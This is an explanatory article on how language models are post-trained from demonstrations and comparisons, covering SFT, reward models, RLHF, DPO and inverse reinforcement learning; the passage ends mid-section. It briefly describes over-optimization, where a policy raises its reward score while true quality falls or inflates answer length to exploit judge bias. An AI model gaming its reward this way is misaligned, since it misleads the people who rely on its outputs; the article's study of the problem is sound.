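# Learning from Demonstrations and Learning from Comparisons in AI Training

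## Two kinds of teaching signal and the ways to combine them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it do what a user asks. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the pre-trained model GPT-3 answered a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog with three more story assignments and no story. The second phase, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant.

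Post-training uses two main kinds of teaching material. A demonstration is an example response, from a person or another model, that the learner copies. A comparison is a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Most developers use both, but the right proportions are disputed, especially now that models often produce better work than the people who write the examples.

### One prompt, two signals

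*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests acknowledging the delay politely, giving a reason and naming a new date, and includes a draft email. Another begins, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

The polite answer on its own is a demonstration. Training on it raises the probability that the model will produce that text after that prompt. The two answers together form a comparison when a label marks the polite one as better. The polite answer is then the chosen response and the curt one is the rejected response.

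A comparison includes an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration lacks. But its label only ranks one answer above the other, so it would be the same if both were poor. Somebody has to write a demonstration, whereas a model can write both answers in a comparison, leaving a person only to choose between them. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations typically cost more to collect.

### The loss functions

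Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses, the model is a *policy*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on demonstrations by minimising the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

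The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the demonstrated responses. Since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, SFT amounts to next-token prediction on the demonstrator's text. Zeng and colleagues point out that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrator's distribution and the model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The loss is therefore lowest when the model replicates the demonstrator exactly, and it does not measure how good the responses are.

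Comparisons need a bridge from "A beats B" to a number that training can optimise. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_A$ to $y_B$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

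The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the choices judges made. The loss is $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))]$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

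The assumption is convenient but sometimes false. People make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random. Pooling judges can also produce preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce. Three people can each rank three answers consistently, yet a majority of them can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

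Once a reward model exists, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to score well on it. The objective has a brake:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that moves too far from the reference model can raise its score while true quality falls (over-optimization). For tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, an automatic check can replace the reward model.

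This objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. So the ideal policy is the reference model, reweighted. With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by about seven. A response that the reference model would never produce keeps probability zero, however high its reward.

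Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, saw that one can run this equation backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

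$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ measure how much the policy has raised or lowered the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, respectively, relative to the reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy to favour the chosen response over the rejected one by a wider margin than the reference model does. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a stronger push for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The updates weaken slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, even after the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is only 53%.

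### The InstructGPT template

Most later recipes are variations on the pipeline OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The pipeline has three stages.

The contractors began by writing demonstrations. The SFT training set covered 12,725 prompts, most of which the contractors had also written. The loss on held-out demonstrations rose after one pass through the data, but human ratings kept improving with further passes, so the researchers chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

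For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs on each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the comparisons far outnumbered the prompts. Most of the ranked outputs came from SFT models, so the demonstrations had already shaped the outputs being compared. The signal was also noisy, with two contractors agreeing on a pair about 73% of the time.

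The last stage needed no new human labels. The policy started as the SFT model and answered 31,144 customer prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, used the scores to adjust the policy. A KL penalty at every token discouraged drift from the SFT model.

Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. These figures reflect the combined effect of demonstrations and comparisons. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was trained only on demonstrations, so comparisons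 added a great deal to what imitation had achieved. But they required extra labelling and computation, and the result does not show how much the same effort spent on more demonstrations would have helped.

### Four places for a demonstration

"Using demonstrations" can mean four different things, and arguments about the mix go wrong when people run them together.

1. *As the starting point.* SFT comes first, and preference training continues from the resulting weights. The demonstrations decide which responses the policy samples early on, and so which ones it can get feedback about. After that they exert no force, and later updates are free to overwrite them.

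2. *As the reference model.* The SFT model stays on as a frozen $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, inside the KL penalty of RLHF or the ratios of DPO. Its pull lasts for the whole of training. Usually one and the same SFT model is both starting point and reference, but the roles do separate: Ouyang and colleagues also tried measuring the KL penalty from plain GPT-3. And where a dataset of comparisons arrives with no SFT model to match, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference by running SFT on the chosen responses, which turns the better half of every comparison into a demonstration.

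3. *As an extra loss term.* Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is a preference loss such as DPO's and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The demonstrations can be a separate dataset or, again, the chosen responses. This term keeps particular responses probable, while a reference model holds the policy near a whole distribution. InstructGPT had a relative of it, a likelihood term on ordinary pre-training text, which the researchers added because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language benchmarks.

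4. *As data from which to infer a reward.* Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best thing to do. In the version that Zeng and colleagues describe, the policy writes its own response to each prompt, the reward model learns to score the demonstration above it, the policy trains against the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. The same reward model can learn from real comparisons at the same time. If the weight on demonstrations is zero, the method reduces to ordinary RLHF.

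The reference model and the extra loss term are both *anchors* that keep the policy near something fixed while comparisons pull it away. IRL instead creates comparisons without judging the responses, always labeling the demonstration as chosen and the model's own output as rejected. This is reasonable while the demonstrator is better than the model, but the labels become wrong once the model is better.

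### Judging, producing and copying

The main argument for comparisons is that people can recognise good work they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons for this reason. They wanted to train robots with many joints and nonhuman bodies, which no person can steer well enough to provide an example. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

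The same asymmetry appears inside a single model. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define a *generation-verification gap* as the quality of the response that a model selects from $N$ of its own drafts, minus the average quality of a single draft. They had two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, write several stories per prompt, compare every pair and submit the overall winner. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, preferred the selected story to a single draft more than half the time from $N=2$ upward. The advantage grew with $N$ and was larger for the bigger model. This result relies on a model as judge, but a second experiment used human readers. The researchers trained the smaller model on comparisons made by a frozen copy of itself, adding new criteria one at a time and using no examples from a better writer. In 70.5% of comparisons, human readers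 preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's.

It is not obvious why judging should be easier to *learn*, since a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that trained it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that if reward models and policies can express the same set of functions, and optimisation is perfect, then RLHF and direct training on the comparisons end at the same policy. In practice, the results differ. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts by two routes, using the same comparisons, SFT checkpoint and optimiser for both. One route ran DPO on the original pairs. The other, which consistently did better, used a reward model to rank 25 fresh samples per prompt, then ran DPO on the best and the worst of them.

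Their preferred explanation is that a good reward model is often a simpler function than a good policy, so it can be learned from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one of equal size. They present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is about the right level of confidence.

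*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges part of this account. It proves that even if writing is harder than judging, a policy that doubles as its own reward model, as in DPO, is not necessarily a worse judge as a result. In its experiments, such models learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start) without being able to generate any. The gap between writing and judging therefore does not explain why these models judge less accurately, but the experiment still shows that the gap exists, since the models could judge what they could not produce.

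Copying has a different limit, because the SFT loss is lowest for a perfect replica of the teacher. More data and training therefore bring the learner closer to its teacher, faults included. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a faithful imitator would assert in half of its answers on the subject. The learner can also end up worse than its teacher, because SFT trains it to continue the demonstrator's text, while in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Nothing in the loss rewards doing better than the demonstrators, although a model that learns from many of them, with different weaknesses, can be steadier than any one of them.

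In an early test on summarisation, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that models trained on comparisons outperformed both the human-written reference summaries and much larger models trained by SFT alone. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), judges preferred the comparison-trained model's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, against 43% for the supervised baseline. The references were summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts, so they were not hard to beat, but imperfect demonstrations are the case of interest here.

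Imitating good examples is an efficient and largely uncontroversial way to improve a weak model. Training is harder when the model's own output is better than the examples. An SFT term then makes the policy worse, a penalty for departing from a reference model trained on those examples discourages improvement, and IRL treats the policy's better answers as rejected. But a policy with no anchor can drift toward outputs that the reward model scores incorrectly. This leaves the question of which signal training should rely on most in such cases. Theory can establish what could be learned from each signal in principle and where a loss function doesn't determine the outcome. Controlled experiments change one ingredient at a time, but mostly on small models. Developers' training reports describe the mixes used in full-scale systems, but usually without a second run that omits an ingredient.

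## Theory: what demonstrations and comparisons each reveal about a goal

The answers people write, and the ones they pick over others, depend on which answers they think are better. Theorists therefore treat demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about a hidden reward function, the $r(x,y)$ of the Bradley–Terry model, and ask how much of that function a learner could infer from each.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

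Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to infer a reward from behaviour, for a demonstrator who behaves optimally. A learner that has inferred the reward can act well in situations the demonstrator never met. Inferring the reward also spares people from writing it by hand, which is hard even for narrow tasks such as getting a robot to insert a peg using camera images (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

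The same behaviour can be optimal under many different rewards. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes all behaviour optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But people make mistakes, and when they do, there may be no reward that makes their behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else.

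Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the mistakes into the model. Applied to prompts and responses, it gives the probability that a demonstrator writes $y$:

$$P(y \mid x, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \exp(\beta\, r(x,y'))}$$

The sum runs over $\mathcal{Y}$, the set of all answers the demonstrator could have given. Here $\beta$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is, whereas in the RLHF objective it set the strength of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator answers at random, and when $\beta$ is large the demonstrator almost always gives the best answer.

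The exponential form comes from the maximum-entropy principle of choosing the least committal distribution that fits what is known. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person whose answers fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. If nothing else is known about the person, the maximum-entropy distribution is the one above, and a larger shortfall means a lower $\beta$.

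Ziebart and colleagues tried the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It learned how strongly the drivers seemed to avoid each type of road and turn. On trips held back from training, its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the real ones, against 72% for a method that always predicted the fastest route. The drivers behaved somewhat like noisy maximisers of a common reward, though the model improved only modestly on that crude method.

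For a comparison, the same model of a fallible person gives:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(x,y_A))}{\exp(\beta\, r(x,y_A)) + \exp(\beta\, r(x,y_B))}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the comparison likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula. It differs from the demonstration likelihood only in the denominator, which sums over the two answers being compared rather than every available answer.

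### Three answers, and a fourth

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ writes them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. SFT on enough of these demonstrations produces a policy with the same probabilities and an average reward of 1.58.

A learner that assumes the formula can do better. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities equals the difference in their rewards, so the learner can infer that A is one point better than B and B is one point better than C. It can then give answer A every time and earn a reward of 2.

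The gain comes from assuming that B and C were mistakes, and then optimising the reward harder than the demonstrator did. If the learner instead acts with the demonstrator's own $\beta$, it reproduces the probabilities it started from and earns 1.58 again. The classic guarantees also cover only matching the demonstrator, not doing better. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. When reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, a learner that matches the expert's average features earns the same as the expert, whatever the weights are.

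With a single prompt, the learner doesn't need to infer a reward, since it could give the most common answer. A reward becomes useful when it carries over to prompts that have no demonstrations. If the demonstrator wrote B and C on purpose, because variety is valuable, a learner that always gives A has misread the data.

Now suppose there is a fourth answer, D, with reward 3, that the demonstrator can't write, such as a shorter proof or a better joke. The demonstrations stay the same, but the learner's conclusions depend on whether it accounts for the fact that the demonstrator can't write D.

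| Answer | Reward | Share of the demonstrations | Expected share if the demonstrator could write all four | Chance that a judge prefers it to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | – |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

SFT pushes the probability of D towards zero, because any probability given to D is taken away from the answers in the data. A learner that infers a reward makes the same mistake if it assumes that the demonstrator could have written D. With a reward of 3, D should have made up 64% of the demonstrations, and the chance of it never appearing in ten would be about one in 30,000. The learner therefore concludes with great confidence that D is bad.

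A judge shown D and A prefers D 73% of the time, and prefers D to B and C even more often, so enough comparisons will rank D first. This formalises the claim that people can recognise work they could not produce, and it explains how training on comparisons can make a model better than its demonstrators.

But a person or a model has to produce D before a judge can see it. A policy that copied the demonstrator perfectly would never sample D, and the KL penalty in RLHF would keep its probability at zero. This is less of a problem for real models, because they give every text a nonzero probability and their pre-training included text by many writers other than the demonstrators. How much a model can learn from comparisons then depends on how often it produces answers like D.

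### What unlimited data leaves open

Even unlimited data cannot fully determine the reward, because a constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt cancels out of both likelihoods. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 fit the example as well as 2, 1 and 0. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique once someone fixes its value for one reference answer. The constant does not affect a model's choice between answers to the same prompt. But each prompt can have its own constant, so scores of 5 for a poem and 3 for a proof do not show that the poem is better.

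The scale of the rewards also can't be determined if the person's reliability, $\beta$, is unknown. Both likelihoods depend only on the product $\beta r$, so rewards of 4, 2 and 0 from a person with $\beta = 0.5$ produce the same data as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 from a person with $\beta = 1$. The ranking is the same in both cases, but scale matters in RLHF because it weighs reward against a KL penalty, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. A developer therefore can't determine from the data alone how strong to make the penalty.

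In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out such ambiguities for a wide range of signals by finding which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly the same, given infinite data and a known $\beta$. Their setting is a decision process, in which an agent moves through a series of states by taking actions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain that text generation fits this description. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the result of adding a token is certain, but no reward is given.

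*Potential shaping* is a change to the reward that often goes undetected. It assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for finished states, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Over a whole sequence the intermediate terms cancel, so the total discounted reward changes by only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. For a language model, shaping can therefore move reward freely between the tokens of an answer, while the total for every answer to the same prompt shifts by the same constant.

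Skalse and colleagues prove that a demonstrator with the right kind of noise reveals the reward up to potential shaping and one further ambiguity, which arises when actions have uncertain results. Noisy comparisons of whole sequences also leave potential shaping open. When actions have certain results, as in plain text, both signals therefore determine the same differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. This holds only if both signals cover the same answers and the assumed models of how people demonstrate and compare are correct. Most practical differences between the signals arise when one of these conditions fails.

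Comparisons have an advantage when an action's result is uncertain. Suppose an AI agent can send a request that succeeds half the time, with a reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure. A demonstrator who chooses to send it reveals only its average reward, which is 4. Rewards of 4 for either result would explain the choice equally well, and so would −2 for success and 10 for failure. If the success rate rises to 90%, the true average becomes 8.8, but the reversed rewards would give −0.8. A judge who compares a successful run with a failed one reveals the two values separately. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the results of actions differ between training and use, a reward inferred from demonstrations can be wrong by any amount. The theorem requires rewards that depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself, which is natural for agents that book flights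 or run code.

Noise in people's choices can reveal more about their goal than error-free choices would. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. A demonstrator who never errs always writes A, which doesn't show whether B is better than C. A judge who never errs ranks all three correctly, but the ranking doesn't show how far apart they are, because rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 would produce the same order as 2, 1 and 0. With the right kind of noise, judges disagree more often about options that are close in reward, so the rate of disagreement measures the distance between them. These distances matter when a model has to choose between a safe option and a gamble. If one action leads to B for certain and another leads to A or C with equal chance, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 make the actions equally good, whereas 2, 1.9 and 0 make the safe action nearly twice as good.

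Neither demonstrations nor comparisons fully determine the reward for behaviour outside the data. A perfect demonstrator visits only some of the possible states, and Skalse and colleagues show that the reward elsewhere can take almost any value, as long as it doesn't make leaving the demonstrated path attractive. Comparisons can cover more behaviour, because a researcher can choose what to show, and a judge can rate a disastrous run that no demonstrator would perform. Noisy comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour, including single steps and doing nothing, would determine the reward of every possible step. No real dataset comes close to covering all of these, so a reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

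Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two signals reduces these ambiguities more than either does alone, provided that each resolves something the other does not. But they add that most signals seem to have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest that data from several environments could help. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a version of this in which an agent works through a series of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration whenever its behaviour surprises that person. For a language model, this is a reason to collect either signal on a wide range of prompts before worrying about the ratio between them.

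### When people err in other ways

The identifiability results assume that the form of human error is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where it is unknown. They describe a person as a reward and a *planner* that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. A learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

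Without assumptions about the planner, the reward cannot be inferred from behaviour. For any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, if only by ignoring the reward and always doing the same thing. The paper's main contribution is to show that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did. If a reasonable explanation says that the person is trying, imperfectly, to achieve something, an almost equally simple one says that the person is trying to achieve the opposite and fails in a consistent way.

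Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since each of these explanations can account for the new behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the silly ones, based on how intricate human biases are and on the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of them. But their proof that a reward and its opposite are about equally simple is enough to show that a preference for simplicity alone can't identify the right explanation. They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as rational that it cannot get from observation.

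The argument also applies to comparisons, because choosing an answer is behaviour too. A judge who tries to pick the better answer makes the same choices as one who wants bad answers and tries, with equal skill, to avoid choosing what they want. This is rarely a concern in practice, since the instructions ask for the better answer and most judges cooperate. Assuming that judges cooperate is a normative assumption, and a sound one. The similar assumption that demonstrators do their best has to cover ability as well as sincerity, because a sincere demonstrator can still be unable to write the best answer.

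Even when people are trying to help, a wrong model of their errors can distort the result. Getting $\beta$ wrong does little damage on its own. A learner that assumes $\beta = 2$ when the true value is 1 infers reward differences half their true size but keeps the ranking.

The pattern of the errors matters more. Suppose people know the right order but answer at random 10% of the time. The demonstrator then writes A in 93% of cases, and B and C in about 3% each, so a learner that assumes the exponential model concludes that B and C are equally good. A judge with the same lapses picks the better answer in 95% of comparisons, whichever pair is shown. The exponential model can't fit that exactly, because it predicts that judges will pick A over C more reliably than A over B. Its best fit puts neighboring answers about 2.3 points apart, whatever the true distances are. With errors like these,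 the learner can recover the order from comparisons but not the distances, and can recover only that A is best from demonstrations.

Systematic errors are worse. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when a person repeats the same mistake, a learner that expects only random noise takes the mistake for a preference. More data then makes it more confident. In demonstrations, an important source of such errors is habit. Zeng and colleagues describe a version of the choice model in which the person starts from a default distribution $\pi^0$ and tilts it towards higher reward, which gives

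$$\log P(y \mid x, r) = \log \pi^0(y \mid x) + \beta\, r(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

Here $\beta$ again measures reliability. A learner can infer only the sum of habit and reward from the demonstrations. If B comes to mind four times as readily as A or C, the demonstrator writes A 38% of the time and B 56% of the time, and a learner that ignores habit ranks B first. An answer the demonstrator cannot write has $\pi^0 = 0$, so its reward could be anything.

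A judge also has biases, such as favouring the answer on the left, but a researcher can average this one out by randomising the order. Bias towards a property of the answers themselves is harder to remove. If A is short, B is long, and length adds 1.5 points to the judge's impression of B, the judge will prefer B 62% of the time, and the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher. Imitation reproduces a bias at the strength it has in the data, but a policy trained against a reward can greatly amplify it by producing answers longer than any the judge saw. Comparisons therefore fail worse in this case, because of the same ability to go beyond the data that made them useful for answer D.

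### Choices from a menu

Jeon, Milli and Dragan propose a single way to interpret demonstrations, comparisons and many other kinds of feedback. They view many kinds, though not all, as choices from a set of options, where the person tends to choose options with higher reward. Interpreting a new kind of feedback requires knowing the options and what each implies about behaviour. A judge chooses between the two answers shown, while a demonstrator chooses from everything they could have done. Switching a robot off is also a choice, between letting it continue and making it stay where it is.

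This view explains why a demonstration can be so informative. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. A person compares two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the one around it. This choice shows that the robot should avoid the rug but gives no information about the goal, because both paths reach it. Demonstrating the path around the rug also means choosing it over all the paths that end elsewhere, so the demonstration rules out rewards under which the goal is bad. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among a thousand can carry about ten.

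Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulation. A learner had to work out a hidden reward that depended on the colour of each square in 25-by-25 grids. In each of ten rounds, it asked for whichever type of feedback would narrow the possibilities most. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustment. Using both led to better behaviour on new grids than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. This matches the usual order of post-training, in which SFT comes before preference training.

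However, the simulated demonstrator always produced the best available path, and the learner knew which paths were available. The result therefore supports starting with demonstrations when the demonstrator is an expert. It has little bearing on cases where the model already outperforms the demonstrator.

That case is harder for the menu view to handle. Jeon and colleagues assume that a demonstrator chooses from all possible behaviours, but they warn that this is risky, because nobody observes the options and a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward. For a person writing text, the guess is nearly always wrong. The real menu contains only what that person can produce in the time available from the ideas that occurred to them. Answer D is not on this menu, so a learner that knew the menu would leave D's reward out of the likelihood and keep its prior belief about D.

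SFT cannot express this, because a language model's probabilities must add up to one across all possible texts. It treats every text the demonstrator didn't write as one they chose not to write. This is mostly harmless when the unwritten texts are worse, as nearly all of them are. It does harm in the few cases where the model's best answers are better than any the demonstrator could write, and these cases become more common as models improve.

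The judge's menu of answers is known because a researcher supplies it, and the judge's choice doesn't rate any answer outside it. But knowing the options doesn't guarantee that the judge understands them. If a judge can't follow either of two proofs, the choice between them is no better than chance, and if the wrong proof is more persuasive, it is worse than chance. A judge can be reliable on easy pairs and useless on hard ones, and using a single $\beta$ for all pairs hides that difference. The menu view correctly explains why comparisons can go beyond the demonstrator, but this advantage lasts only as long as judges can tell which answer is better.

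The view also affects how developers can use data that falls between the two types. When a person edits a model's answer, a developer can use the edited text as a demonstration, which treats it as the best of all possible answers. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the edit can instead count as a comparison between the original and the edited version. This assumes only that the edit improved the answer, which is much more likely to be true.

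Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for language models ranks the demonstration above the model's own output by default. That ranking reflects a choice the demonstrator made only if they saw the output and rewrote it.

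## Theory: why a preference loss alone leaves the model's output open

A comparison ranks two responses, but a policy must assign a probability to every response it could write. RLHF addresses this with a reward model, which also scores responses that nobody compared. DPO trains the policy only on the compared pairs, and its loss leaves much of the policy undetermined.

### Two probabilities, one constraint

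The DPO loss depends on the policy only through $h_w - h_l$, which compares how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response with how much it has raised that of the rejected one. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities, for example by making both responses a thousand times less likely, therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this *likelihood underdetermination* in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

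In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as a single constraint on two unknowns. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 2% and the rejected one 1%, $\beta$ is 1, and the target is for the chosen response to win ten times in eleven. The loss is then lowest when the chosen response is exactly 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 40% and 2% meet that condition, but they make both responses more likely, including the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4% and 0.02% also meet it, and they make both less likely, including the chosen one. Because probabilities add up to one, the two can rise only so far, but they can keep falling toward zero and still meet the condition.

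The lost probability has to go somewhere. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use an example with three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds one comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$. The reference model gives $a$ and $b$ the same probability, so the DPO loss simplifies to

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

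Any policy that gives $b$ no probability and $a$ some probability minimises this loss. The response $c$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the policy can give it whatever probability is left.

| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimiser of DPO plus imitation of $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

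The policy in the second row fits the data perfectly but is worse than the model before training. Adding the loss term $-\log\pi(a)$, which is SFT on the chosen response, rules out this policy because the term is lowest when $a$ has all the probability.

Liu and colleagues adapted the example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). In the original, the reference model never produces $c$, but a policy that produces it 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. RLHF can't reach that policy, because it keeps the probability of $c$ at zero. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach with a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but the reverse is false.

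RLHF has a weaker version of the same problem when the reference model gives $c$ some probability, as in the table. If the reward model scores $c$ and $a$ equally, RLHF keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the reference model, so once $b$ drops to zero, $a$ has 82% and $c$ has 18%. The even split in the second row would require a reward model that scores $c$ about $1.5\beta$ higher than $a$, although no judge saw $c$. In practice, RLHF has some protection because the policy generates its own responses during training, so the KL penalty applies to $c$ whenever the policy produces it. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes, but the KL penalty kept RLHF from reproducing them.

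### Why the reference model doesn't close the gap

The reference model need not hold $c$ down, even though DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same DPO loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset.

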